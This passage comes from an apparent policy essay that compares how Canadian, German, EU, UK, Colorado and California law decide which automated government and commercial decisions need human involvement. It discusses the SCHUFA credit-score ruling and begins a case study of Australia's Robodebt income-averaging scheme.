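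The visa system had a weaker check. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) for that system came with a review that the National Research Council prepared in 2018, before the directive existed. The department acknowledged that this review did not cover everything in the directive.

Level I systems do not need a peer review. If officials wrongly place a project at Level I, it never reaches a reviewer who might have noticed the mistake. Checking a few randomly chosen Level I assessments each year would take little work and help show how often this happens.

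Outsiders can't easily tell how well departments comply. During the directive's third review, in 2022, critics and other interested groups asked for open data on compliance, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The Secretariat put off some important questions to later reviews, including how to score the questionnaire and whether low-impact projects have adequate safeguards. But it strengthened the rules on explanation, bias testing and peer review in 2023, and added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts in 2025.

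These changes also make the levels harder to compare over time. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, noted that the Secretariat had repeatedly updated the criteria and scoring, and that its staff called the assessment a work in progress. An earlier version had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. A project rated Level II in 2022 might be rated differently today, even if the system and its effects have not changed.

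Canada published its first government-wide register of AI systems in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that departments used 86% of the systems internally, to make their work more efficient. The entries gave technical descriptions but left out much about the officials' discretion, their training and how they handled uncertainty. Das and colleagues warned that such a register could become a "performative compliance exercise". They did not study the impact assessments, so their findings do not show that departments choose the wrong levels. But an outsider would need the missing information to judge whether an official who makes the final decision does more than approve the system's answer.

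### What counts as minor

Even an honest official with a perfect questionnaire would have to decide what "moderate" or "high" impact means, and the same loss can be trivial to one person and ruinous to another. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of a person's money. On that assumption, losing $300 to an error hurts someone who has $600 about 69 times as much as someone who has $30,000. The ratio could be higher still if the loss leaves the poorer person unable to pay the rent.

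Officials grade a system once for everybody, so they cannot allow for these differences in each case. They do have to answer questions about disadvantaged groups and people with disabilities. Their answers might show that many of a system's clients are poor, but will not identify the client whose rent is due on Friday. To find her, the department would have to collect more personal information, which invades people's privacy and may raise the project's score for data risk.

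Grading by impact also requires a choice between the typical case and the worst one. If a system makes 1,000 mistakes, of which 990 cost the affected person $100 and ten cost $50,000, the typical mistake costs $100, the average costs $599 and the worst costs $50,000. Under a rule that allows automation only where an error costs less than $2,000, the system would pass on the typical and average figures but fail on the worst.

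None of these figures is obviously the right one. Powell preferred to fit procedures to typical cases, but here the typical figure leaves out ten people who suffer more than 80% of the total harm. A worst-case test would rule out almost every automated system, since even a spam filter can hide a job offer. The average is a reasonable compromise if the concern is total harm, but it doesn't help the ten people. It might be more useful to ask whether they could identify themselves in time, for instance by phoning an official with the power to stop the payment from being taken.

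A rule about who may decide also has to rely on an estimate of impact, because the actual harm becomes known only after the machine has decided. When officials grade a visa system, they may expect a wrong refusal to postpone a holiday, and later learn that one applicant missed his mother's funeral. What they learn can only improve the grade for future applicants. The 2024 draft would help with this by making departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff overrode the system.

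Even a reversible mistake does harm until someone corrects it. Full back pay, for example, would not have restored the home that Eldridge's family lost in the meantime.

A decision is also reversible only for people who challenge it. Suppose a system wrongly stops a benefit of $20 a day for 100 people, and 40 of them appeal and win after a month. Those 40 each go without $600 temporarily. The other 60 each lose $7,300 over the following year, much as they would if there were no appeal. Whether a mistake is brief and reversible therefore depends on how quickly the agency hears appeals and how many people know they can make one. Under the 2024 draft, departments would have to make sure that appeals are timely, effective and easy to reach.

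This makes the cost-of-error rule partly circular. A hearing seems most necessary where a mistake would do lasting harm, but whether the harm lasts depends on the procedure for correcting it. An agency could make a decision eligible for automation under the rule by hiring enough staff to settle every appeal in two days. This is attractive if procedure matters because it prevents harm. Someone who values procedure for its own sake would object that people whom the machine correctly refused still had no hearing.

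In *Algorithmic Decision-Making: The Right to Explanation and the Significance of Stakes*, the philosophers Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024) examined the common claim that high-stakes decisions give people a right to an explanation and low-stakes decisions do not. They accepted that the general idea is clear, but found the details lacking.

There are at least two possible reasons to match safeguards to the stakes. One is that people have no claim to an explanation or a hearing until enough is at stake. In that case it makes sense to set a threshold, and nobody below it has grounds for complaint. The other is that everyone has a claim, and the stakes determine how much should be spent on meeting it. A person with a small claim should then get whatever safeguards are cheap. If a system can produce an accurate explanation for a fraction of a cent, even a driver with a parking fine should get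 one, and more people should have access to human review as it becomes cheaper.

The Canadian directive has elements of both ideas. Under its definition of procedural fairness, the law requires more fairness for more significant decisions, and several of the duties increase gradually with the impact level. But the requirement for a human decision-maker begins abruptly. A project with 87 points needs one while a project with 84 does not, although the people affected would hardly notice the three-point difference.

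### Germany's no-discretion test

German law offers a way to avoid most of these difficulties, because its test does not depend on the stakes. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the official has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An administrative act is a binding decision in an individual case, such as a permit or an order to pay. Officials have discretion when the law allows but does not require them to act. They have a margin of judgement when they must assess something the law does not define exactly, such as whether a candidate is suited to a post.

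A lawyer can usually apply this test by reading the statute that governs the decision, without guessing how much money the applicants have or what they might miss. Requiring legal permission also gives the public some control over automation, since an agency cannot introduce a system on its own to save money.

The test is also plausibly connected to procedural justice. If the facts leave an official no choice, a person who speaks to her can correct the facts but cannot get much of what people want from a hearing, such as mercy or an exception. Replacing her with a machine that applies the same fixed rule therefore takes less away from people than replacing an official who has discretion.

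But establishing the facts can require judgement even if the rule is fixed. The form that recorded an amputee as having no foot problems may have fed into a definite formula. The German test seems safest where the facts are also simple, such as a date of birth or a salary that an employer has already reported.

A legislature can also make a decision suitable for automation by removing the official's discretion. The test protects discretion where it exists but gives nobody a reason to preserve it. Suppose a housing officer may waive a penalty for a tenant who was in hospital. If legislators abolish the waiver, a machine may impose the penalty, but the tenant loses both the exception and the officer who could have granted it.

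Canada also checks whether a decision involves judgement before it considers impact. According to the Secretariat's guide, the directive does not cover systems that automate calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria without replacing judgement, such as a program that excludes applicants under 18 because the regulations set that age limit. A Canadian department therefore needs a human decision-maker only if the decision involves judgement and the system is at Level III or IV, while the German test requires one whenever the decision involves judgement.

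### The structure of the choice

The philosopher Atay Kozlovski also argues that whether people should delegate a choice depends on its structure, not its stakes. The philosopher Ruth Chang's work on hard choices helps show what structure could mean. In an easy choice, the reasons favour one option. In a hard choice, each option is better in some respects, but neither is better overall and they are not equally good.

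A council official might have to choose between funding a clinic and funding a library. After considering all the reasons, she doesn't think that either is better. If they were equally good, a small advantage, such as an extra $100 for the library, should settle the matter. But she still doesn't think the library is better, which suggests that the two were never equal. More information may not help her, because she already knows the relevant facts. She has to commit to one option and take responsibility for it.

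People and machines can be compared by error rate only when a decision has a right answer. If neither the clinic nor the library is the right choice, the official cannot get it wrong, and no machine can choose more accurately than she does. The formula for weighing accuracy against procedure then cannot determine which of them should decide. Any reason to prefer the official would have to come from outside the formula, perhaps that voters can hold her or her employer to account.

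A choice can be hard even when little is at stake, as when a teacher awarding a small prize finds that two poems are good in different ways. A high-stakes choice can also be easy, since a hospital must not give penicillin to a patient with a severe allergy to it. If the structure of a choice determines whether a machine may make it, a machine could block the prescription but should leave the prize to the teacher.

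Yet stakes seem to matter in some hard choices. Few people would object if an app chose between two equally tempting restaurants, or if the teacher tossed a coin. They would be more troubled if a council tossed a coin between the clinic and the library. A defender of Kozlovski's view could reply that the council owes the public a choice that somebody stands behind. That is persuasive, but people would surely also be troubled because the clinic and the library matter more to them than dinner does.

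An official may also have legal discretion in an easy case, where the reasons all point the same way, such as a routine application that every colleague would approve. The German test would bar a machine from deciding such a case, while a test based on hard choices would allow it. Applying the second test would require separating the easy cases from the hard ones first. IRCC's system does this when it separates routine visa applications from complex ones, and if it sorts an application wrongly, that application may never get the attention it needs.

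### Three decisions under both tests

A tax assessment, a parking fine and a visa refusal show where the Canadian and German tests give different results. German tax offices and the authorities that impose fines follow their own codes, and Canada's directive covers neither its tax agency nor city parking departments. These examples therefore compare the ideas behind the two tests rather than the exact scope of either law.

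| Decision | Grading by impact | No-discretion test |
|---|---|---|
| Large income tax assessment under fixed rules | A human may have to decide | A machine may decide if the law permits it |
| Small parking fine | A machine may decide | A human must decide if officials can choose whether to pursue the offence |
| Refusal of a visitor visa | A machine may decide at Level II | A human must decide if the refusal depends on judgement |

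The no-discretion test works better than strict grading by impact when the law determines a tax from undisputed figures. An unexpected $20,000 tax bill could ruin a small business, so that grading might require a human, but an official who repeated the calculation would add little and might make an arithmetic mistake. German tax law also has a sensible way to catch unusual cases. A taxpayer can use a special field on the return to ask an official to consider something, and an official must then handle that point. A request to cancel the debt because of hardship requires a separate decision, which does involve discretion.

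The results are reversed for the parking fine. The sum is small for most people, so grading by impact would leave the fine to a machine. But German officials have discretion over whether to pursue minor offences, and a driver who stopped in a no-parking zone to help an injured cyclist would want to explain this to someone who could let her off. Having an official study every fine before the city sends it would be wasteful, and a quick human review for drivers who object would probably be enough. Still, the test does account for the possibility that the driver has a good excuse, which grading by the size of the fine would miss.

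A visa officer often has to judge whether an applicant will leave at the end of the visit. Reasonable officers can disagree about this, so Germany's no-discretion test reserves the refusal for a human, while IRCC's Level II grade does not. In practice, only IRCC officers refuse applications, which is closer to the German test than to Canada's directive. The German test would let a machine refuse an applicant who had failed to pay the fee, because that takes no judgment, even though the impact on her might be the same.

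The two tests agree about many other decisions. Both would let a machine check that a library user is over 18 and would require a person to decide whether to take a child away from her parents. They disagree most seriously about decisions that combine fixed rules with high stakes, such as ending a benefit because a claimant's recorded income is above the limit. The German test would allow a legislature to leave that decision to a machine. If the record is wrong, the claimant can lose her income without anyone having looked at her case, and that harm is no smaller because an official would have had no discretion either.

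## European and American law: defining a significant decision

Legislators who want to protect people in serious decisions must define which decisions those are. They can write a general standard, such as "significantly affects", and leave regulators and courts to apply it, or they can list subjects, such as loans, housing and jobs. European data protection law uses a standard, while the European Union's AI Act and the newest laws in Colorado and California use lists. None of these laws scores each system separately, as Canada does, or depends on whether an official has discretion, as in Germany.

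A general standard can cover a case nobody foresaw, but a company may wait years for a court to decide whether its system qualifies. A list of covered decisions gives an answer sooner, but the answer may be a bad one, and a company can sometimes escape the list by describing the same system differently. With either method, legislators also have to decide how much of the work a computer must do before the law's protection applies.

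### From France in 1978 to Article 22

In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identification number. The outcry led to the data protection law of January 1978. Its second article barred courts from basing any decision that assessed a person's behaviour on an automated profile of his personality. Government offices and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for their decision. The law also entitled people to know and challenge the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

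The French parliament's rule covered any decision that involved assessing a person's behaviour, whether or not the decision was important. This fits the argument that individual judgement matters most where an institution is blaming somebody. Importance became a condition in 1995, when the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to automated decisions that had legal effects or significantly affected them, but only if the computer was evaluating something personal, such as their work, creditworthiness or conduct.

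Under the directive, a company could automate a decision about a contract if it gave the applicant what she had asked for. To automate a refusal, it needed safeguards, such as a chance for her to give her point of view. Some American laws on medical coverage now make a similar distinction between approvals and refusals.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018 and dropped this distinction. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union read this as a prohibition, which applies even if the person never invokes it. A company may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and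 provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

These exceptions are broad. An online lender can argue that it cannot offer its contracts without instant answers, and a tax office can cite a statute. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result. Article 22's general rule excludes machines from significant decisions, but many people end up with only a right to contest the result.

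### What counts as solely automated and significant

Europe's data protection regulators explained in guidelines revised in 2018 that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee pass on the computer's answer. The employee must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the result. But Article 22 does not apply to the decisions of a reviewer who studies every file and then agrees with the computer 99% of the time, even if an outsider could not tell her apart from an employee who only clicks "confirm".

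The regulators' examples of legal effects include cancelling a contract, denying housing benefit and refusing citizenship. Their examples of similarly significant effects include being refused credit, a job, health care or a university place. They thought an advertisement for a fashion shop, aimed at women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region, would not normally have such an effect. But they thought advertising could qualify if it exploited someone's weakness, for instance by repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to a person in financial trouble.

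This approach takes people's circumstances into account, which a list cannot easily do, but it also makes it hard to predict which decisions will count as significant. In a case the Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found her a poor risk. The Court treated the refusal as an automated decision under Article 22. It is hard to look for work without a phone, though many people would call €10 a month trivial.

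### When a credit score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* concerned SCHUFA, a German company that compares people with others who have similar characteristics to predict whether they will repay their debts, and sells the resulting scores to lenders. After SCHUFA supplied negative information about a woman the Court called OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

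The data protection authority in Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and OQ took the matter to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

The judges split Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, a computer must have made it alone, and it must significantly affect the person. They read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. No human took part in calculating the score, so the second condition was easily met. For the third, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused almost everyone whose score was too low. They concluded that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

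The judges were worried about a gap in the law that could have let OQ lose a loan because of a calculation nobody had to explain to her. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, she could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA. She could have asked the lender, but lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores. The lender might also have avoided Article 22 by having an employee sign the refusal.

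After the CJEU's judgment, whether a step prepares a decision or makes it depends on how far the step determines the result, and it no longer matters much who announces that result. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that the credit agency must now comply with Article 22, as well as the lender. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* was also concerned about scores that settle the outcome, but it restricted the judge who used the score, not the company that produced it.

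It is difficult to measure how strongly a lender draws on a score, because that depends on what the lender would have done with the same applicants if their scores had been higher. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If 90 of those 97 earn too little for the loan anyway, the score has changed the result for only seven. A second bank might refuse only 40 of the same 100 people. SCHUFA's calculation would then be a decision about the first bank's customers and perhaps not about the second's, and SCHUFA might not know which bank relied strongly on its scores.

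The same reasoning can apply to steps before the score. A phone company's billing program might automatically report an unpaid bill to the agency, and the report might nearly always push a customer's score below the bank's minimum. The report would then determine the result as firmly as the score does. The Court did not have to decide which earlier steps the reasoning covers.

Responsibility for correcting mistakes is also divided. An agency employee can delete a false debt, but a bank employee has to grant the loan and may not know why the score is low. OQ could need help from both employees, and the bank may have lent its money to someone else by the time they act.

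Despite these problems, lenders' reliance on a shared score is a good reason to regulate the score itself. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable borrowers. If they assess people separately and their mistakes are unrelated, only one reliable borrower in 1,000 is refused by all three. If they all rely on one score that is wrong about 10% of reliable borrowers, 100 in 1,000 are. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, but the errors do much more harm in the second, because the people wrongly refused by one lender cannot get a loan from the others. A rule that applied to each lender's refusal separately would not account for this.

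Under the judgment, a national law can still authorise credit scores if it includes safeguards. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law did so. They had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulates how companies use a score but not how an agency produces one.

### Britain's reform and a European proposal

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with new rules that took effect in February 2026. The rules still cover decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but companies may now make most of these decisions automatically without relying on a contract, a statute or consent. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive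 data, such as health records.

In effect, Parliament replaced a rule against automated decisions, which had wide exceptions, with a right to contest them. Little has changed for a borrower whose online lender could already rely on the contract exception. Someone whose case fitted none of the exceptions has lost more, because she now has to notice the decision and complain about it.

The act also defines a decision as solely automated if it involves no *meaningful* human involvement, which turns the regulators' earlier advice into law. Ministers can make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement or as a significant effect. They could use this power to make the standard clearer by gradually building a list of clear cases, but they could also exempt decisions that a court would have considered serious.

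In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change, rewriting Article 22 to state when organisations may automate a significant decision. Under its wording, automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. This would settle an argument about the contract exception in favour of companies. The proposal does not seem to have become law by early October 2026, so the 2018 text still appears to apply.

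### The AI Act's list

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its third annex lists uses of AI that count as high-risk in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. The listed uses in employment include filtering job applications, placing targeted job advertisements and helping to end a work relationship. Those in essential services include credit scoring, public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance.

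A system on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, including when it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment. A program that removes duplicate job applications would probably qualify. The company that supplies the system decides whether the exemption applies and must document its reasons.

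A listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which prevents most suppliers of scoring tools from claiming the exemption for preparatory work. SCHUFA made more or less that argument about its scores. A credit score is a profile, so its supplier can't claim the exemption by saying that the score only prepares a bank's decision. A tool that sorts photographs of damaged cars for an insurer might be exempt, since it evaluates cars rather than people.

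The AI Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. The Act would therefore not apply to a simple program that stops someone's benefits, although Article 22 of the GDPR might. The Act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, also omits most decisions about online accounts. The Commission can add uses in the list's eight existing areas if they are at least as risky as those already there, so the list can grow through a test that resembles a legal standard.

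For listed systems, the AI Act requires testing, record-keeping and a design that lets people oversee and override the system. It does not generally require a human to make the decision. Article 86 also entitles people to a clear account of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (Douglas, 2025, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*).

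Douglas, a biomedical ethicist at Monash University, doubts that companies using complex models can provide such an account. They would have to rely on methods that only approximate how the model reached its answer, and the approximation may be wrong. He would allow fully automated decisions only from models simple enough to trace, and would ban them where the outcome depends on what a person chooses to do, such as whether to repay a loan. This ban would go further than any of these laws. It would rule out automatic loan decisions based on SCHUFA's scores, however accurate, but let a bank manager make the same kind of prediction with less evidence.

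None of the high-risk duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them. The duties for uses on the list now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028.

### Colorado's consequential decisions

In 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, but it repealed the law before it took effect. One reason was probably federal pressure. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump singled out the Colorado law and directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, came to think it had been "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace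 2024 law* (2026).

The governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the old one's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

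The new law protects people in *consequential decisions*, which are decisions about pay, some decisions about price, and decisions about access to education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. It excludes advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search, content moderation and fraud prevention.

They also excluded "low-stakes or routine" decisions, but only those that do not materially influence someone's eligibility, price or access in a listed subject, so the words "low-stakes" have little effect. Refusing someone a store card with a $100 limit is a consequential decision even if the customer has four other cards, because the card is a lending service. But a woman who earns her living from online videos gets no protection if software deletes her channel, because that is content moderation.

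Colorado's law can apply even when very little of a decision is automated. The computer's output has to be more than a trivial factor in the decision and has to affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The law can therefore cover a loan decision even if the loan officer considers the score along with nine other factors and makes up her own mind.

The person receives notice that the company uses such a system. If the decision goes against her, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the computer's role in plain language. She can correct false information, but she has no right to have a score or prediction corrected. She can also ask for human review. The reviewer must have training, enough information to understand the output, and authority to overrule it. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and not simply default to the computer's answer.

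But companies have to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Suppose a landlord pays $2 to screen each applicant by computer, and a proper review costs $60. The landlord might call that unreasonable, while the applicant might think it cheap compared with losing a home. The law does not settle which of them is right. The attorney general has to adopt rules on these rights by January 2027 and could clarify the point. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it.

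### California's significant decisions

California has set a much higher threshold for automation. The California Privacy Protection Agency's November 2024 draft would have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, including a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. One critic objected in comments to the agency that a human decision does not become automated just because technology informed it. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025), the agency simplified and narrowed its definition in May 2025 after broad criticism.

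The final rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. California thus adopted the critic's position, less than two years after the Court of Justice had rejected a similar one. Under the California definition, a lender is outside the rules if a person properly reviews the score and the rest of the file, even when the score nearly always determines the outcome. Clearwater stresses in *CCPA's New Era* that human involvement requires active analysis and the authority to change the outcome.

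The rules cover *significant decisions* about financial services, housing, education, health care, and employment or independent contracting. An earlier draft also covered behavioural advertising, but the agency removed it, according to AdExchanger, a trade publication for advertisers. The underlying privacy law exempts much of the data that federal finance and credit-reporting laws already regulate, so the rules affect lending less than one might expect from the list.

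The regulations came into force in January 2026, but businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. They will then have to give notice, explain the technology on request and usually let people opt out. A business can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, though an appeal could come too late for a tenant who needs a flat this week.

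California has separate rules for dismissal. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on automated management because, HR Dive reported, he thought it would burden businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". A narrower version became law on 30 September 2026 and will apply from July 2027. The statute (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies *primarily* on such a system must direct a person to corroborate the result, and must tell the employee that it has done so. If the reviewer finds the output misleading or can't corroborate it, the employer may not use it.

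CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) suggests that the reviewer will have to examine evidence such as personnel files, colleagues' reviews and interviews. The statute requires less, since it lists these only as examples and also allows the reviewer to use the data behind the computer's answer. If a faulty scanner recorded a warehouse worker as idle for three hours, a manager could check the same scanner log and wrongly confirm the record.

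Legislators also shortened the list as the bill progressed. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, a May 2026 version defined employment decisions to include pay, hours, hiring and promotion, and counted independent contractors as workers. In June the bill still covered "deactivation", which usually means closing a gig worker's account, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). The final law covers only the discipline and dismissal of employees, though the word "deactivation" remains in one clause about the burden of proof, apparently by mistake.

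A company can exploit such a narrow list without lying. If its scheduling software stops offering an employee shifts, she loses her income just as if the company had dismissed her, but her manager can say that the company still employs her and has not disciplined her.

### How much automation is enough

The laws differ at least as much in the automation they require as in the decisions they cover.

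| Law | Status in October 2026 | Decisions covered | Automation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Legal or similarly significant effects | No real human involvement, or a score that largely settles the result |
| UK act of 2025 | In force | Same standard | No meaningful human involvement |
| EU AI Act, third annex | High-risk duties begin December 2027 | List | AI that materially influences the outcome, or profiles people |
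| Colorado | Begins January 2027 | List | More than a trivial factor, and affects the outcome |
| California privacy rules | Duties on automated decisions begin January 2027 | List | Replaces or substantially replaces a human |
| California law on dismissal | Begins July 2027 | Discipline and dismissal | Bars sole reliance, and requires corroboration for primary reliance |

A high threshold encourages companies to add a human reviewer. This is good if she improves the decision or gives people a real hearing. If she only makes the decision look less automated, people pay for her time and also lose their protection. A low threshold removes this incentive, but it covers so many decisions that legislators hesitate to grant strong rights. Colorado's law applies to almost any use of a score in a listed subject, but it guarantees human review only where that is commercially reasonable. Article 22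 is a prohibition, but it applies to far fewer decisions.

The California law on dismissal avoids some of this trade-off by setting two thresholds, so that the employer's duties increase as it relies more on an automated system. But a manager who receives a report from the system and a complaint from a supervisor may not know which she primarily relied on. If an employee shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This gives managers a reason to write down why they dismissed someone.

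### A job advert, a credit score and a suspended account

Suppose a warehouse company advertises jobs on a social network, and the network's software learns to show the advert mainly to men under 40. A 52-year-old woman who would have applied never sees it. The Colorado and California lists exclude advertising, so neither covers her case. Article 22 probably doesn't either, because a single advert rarely has a significant effect, although the regulators count the denial of a job opportunity as significant. The AI Act covers the case most clearly, since its annex includes targeted job advertisements, but the network might still argue that it built its software to place adverts of every kind.

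Missing one advert does her little harm. If the software behaves the same way for every employer in the city, she may go months without hearing about jobs she could have done. She also can't contest a decision she doesn't know about. Having a person choose the audience for each advert would be slow and might be no fairer, and few people would say that anyone owes her a hearing. Testing who sees the adverts would be more useful. The cost-of-error rule fits this case poorly because it offers a choice between leaving the software alone and replacing it with human judgement.

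Credit scoring is an easier case for laws that list the decisions they cover. The AI Act names it, and Colorado's law covers lending. A Colorado lender can usually meet the notice requirements with the notice federal law already requires, so the new law may add little for lending. California's rules don't apply if a person properly reviews each application. In the EU, the result depends on how strongly the lender relies on the score, which the applicant has almost no way to find out. OQ benefited from a court's finding about how banks generally behave. An applicant to a small lender with unusual practices might have to prove herself that it relied strongly on the score, and by then she will probably have borrowed elsewhere or given up.

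Whether these laws cover a suspended account depends on what the account is for. A delivery driver who works through an app can lose his whole income when the company suspends him. Colorado's law covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so it doesn't protect a driver who is an independent contractor. California's law on dismissal also excludes him, but the state's privacy rules cover contractors. In the EU, the AI Act lists systems that help to end work relationships, and Article 22 of the GDPR applies if no human was really involved.

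Even judges can find it hard to decide whether a person played a real part in a decision. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted that Uber's staff had looked into suspected fraud before the company closed several drivers' accounts. The appeal court considered much the same facts in 2023 and disagreed, because Uber had not shown that its staff's part in the decisions was more than symbolic.

If the account is a personal page on a social network, it is on none of the lists, and Article 22 applies only if losing it is significant. Losing it would merely annoy most people, but a baker who takes all her orders through the page might have to close her business. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, avoids this distinction by giving everyone the reasons for the suspension and a complaint procedure in which the platform may not rely on automation alone. Offering this to everyone is practical because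 few people with trivial losses will bother to complain.

If a payment company freezes an account because it suspects fraud, Colorado's exclusion for fraud prevention probably applies. The legislators had a reason for the exclusion, since a thief can empty an account while a reviewer reads the file. But the freeze may leave the customer unable to buy food, and the company could claim the exclusion by describing an ordinary commercial dispute as suspected fraud. A narrower exclusion could let software freeze the account at once and require a person to review the freeze within a day.

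The EU has gone further for people who work through apps. Its 2024 directive on platform work, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This applies the cost-of-error rule to one kind of decision without requiring an estimate of each worker's loss. But the directive addresses only the harm of wrongly suspending someone. If a thief takes over a driver's account overnight, or a passenger reports an assault, leaving the account open until an employee reviews the case could do more harm than a mistaken one-hour suspension.

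## Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system: small decisions made in bulk

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. In Michigan, during some of the same years, a similar system accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, and most of the accusations were false. Laws that protect people in significant decisions can miss the scale of such harm because they usually apply to one decision at a time, and a demand that a former welfare recipient repay A$1,500 looks minor beside a dismissal or a prison sentence.

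### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Many Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, so that someone who earns nothing for a while gets help when she needs it. Recipients reported these earnings to Centrelink, the government's welfare agency. Their employers reported earnings to the tax office once a year and did not have to say exactly when the person had worked.

The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared the two sets of records for years. It treated a mismatch as a reason to look at someone's file, and its officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. An officer would contact the recipient and, if that didn't clear the matter up, get more precise figures from the employer. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led a royal commission (a public inquiry) into the scheme, explained what changed in the overview of her report, which appears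 in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Under Robodebt:

1. The system compared the employer's annual figure with the earnings the recipient had declared.
2. If they differed, the department told her to go online and explain.
3. If she did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly over the fortnights in the employer's report.
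4. Where the average was too high for the benefit she had received in a fortnight, the system recorded an overpayment. The department then demanded the money back and could add a 10% penalty.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight in a shop for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. While claiming, she truthfully reports no earnings. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$13,000 that year. The system spreads this over 26 fortnights, or A$500 each, so she seems to have hidden A$500 of income every time she claimed. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), the system calculates that she received A$200 too much each fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. With the penalty, the department demands A$2,860, although she owes nothing.

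Averaging also understates her earnings in the months when she had the job, but she wasn't claiming benefits then, so the two errors don't cancel out. If her employer had given the exact dates, the system would have divided A$13,000 by 13 and found no debt. The method was safe only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, pointed out in *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

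### The burden of proof

Robodebt required recipients to find evidence that they did not owe a debt, whereas previously the department had to find evidence that they did. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. Others confirmed online that their annual income total was correct, without being warned that the department would then average it.

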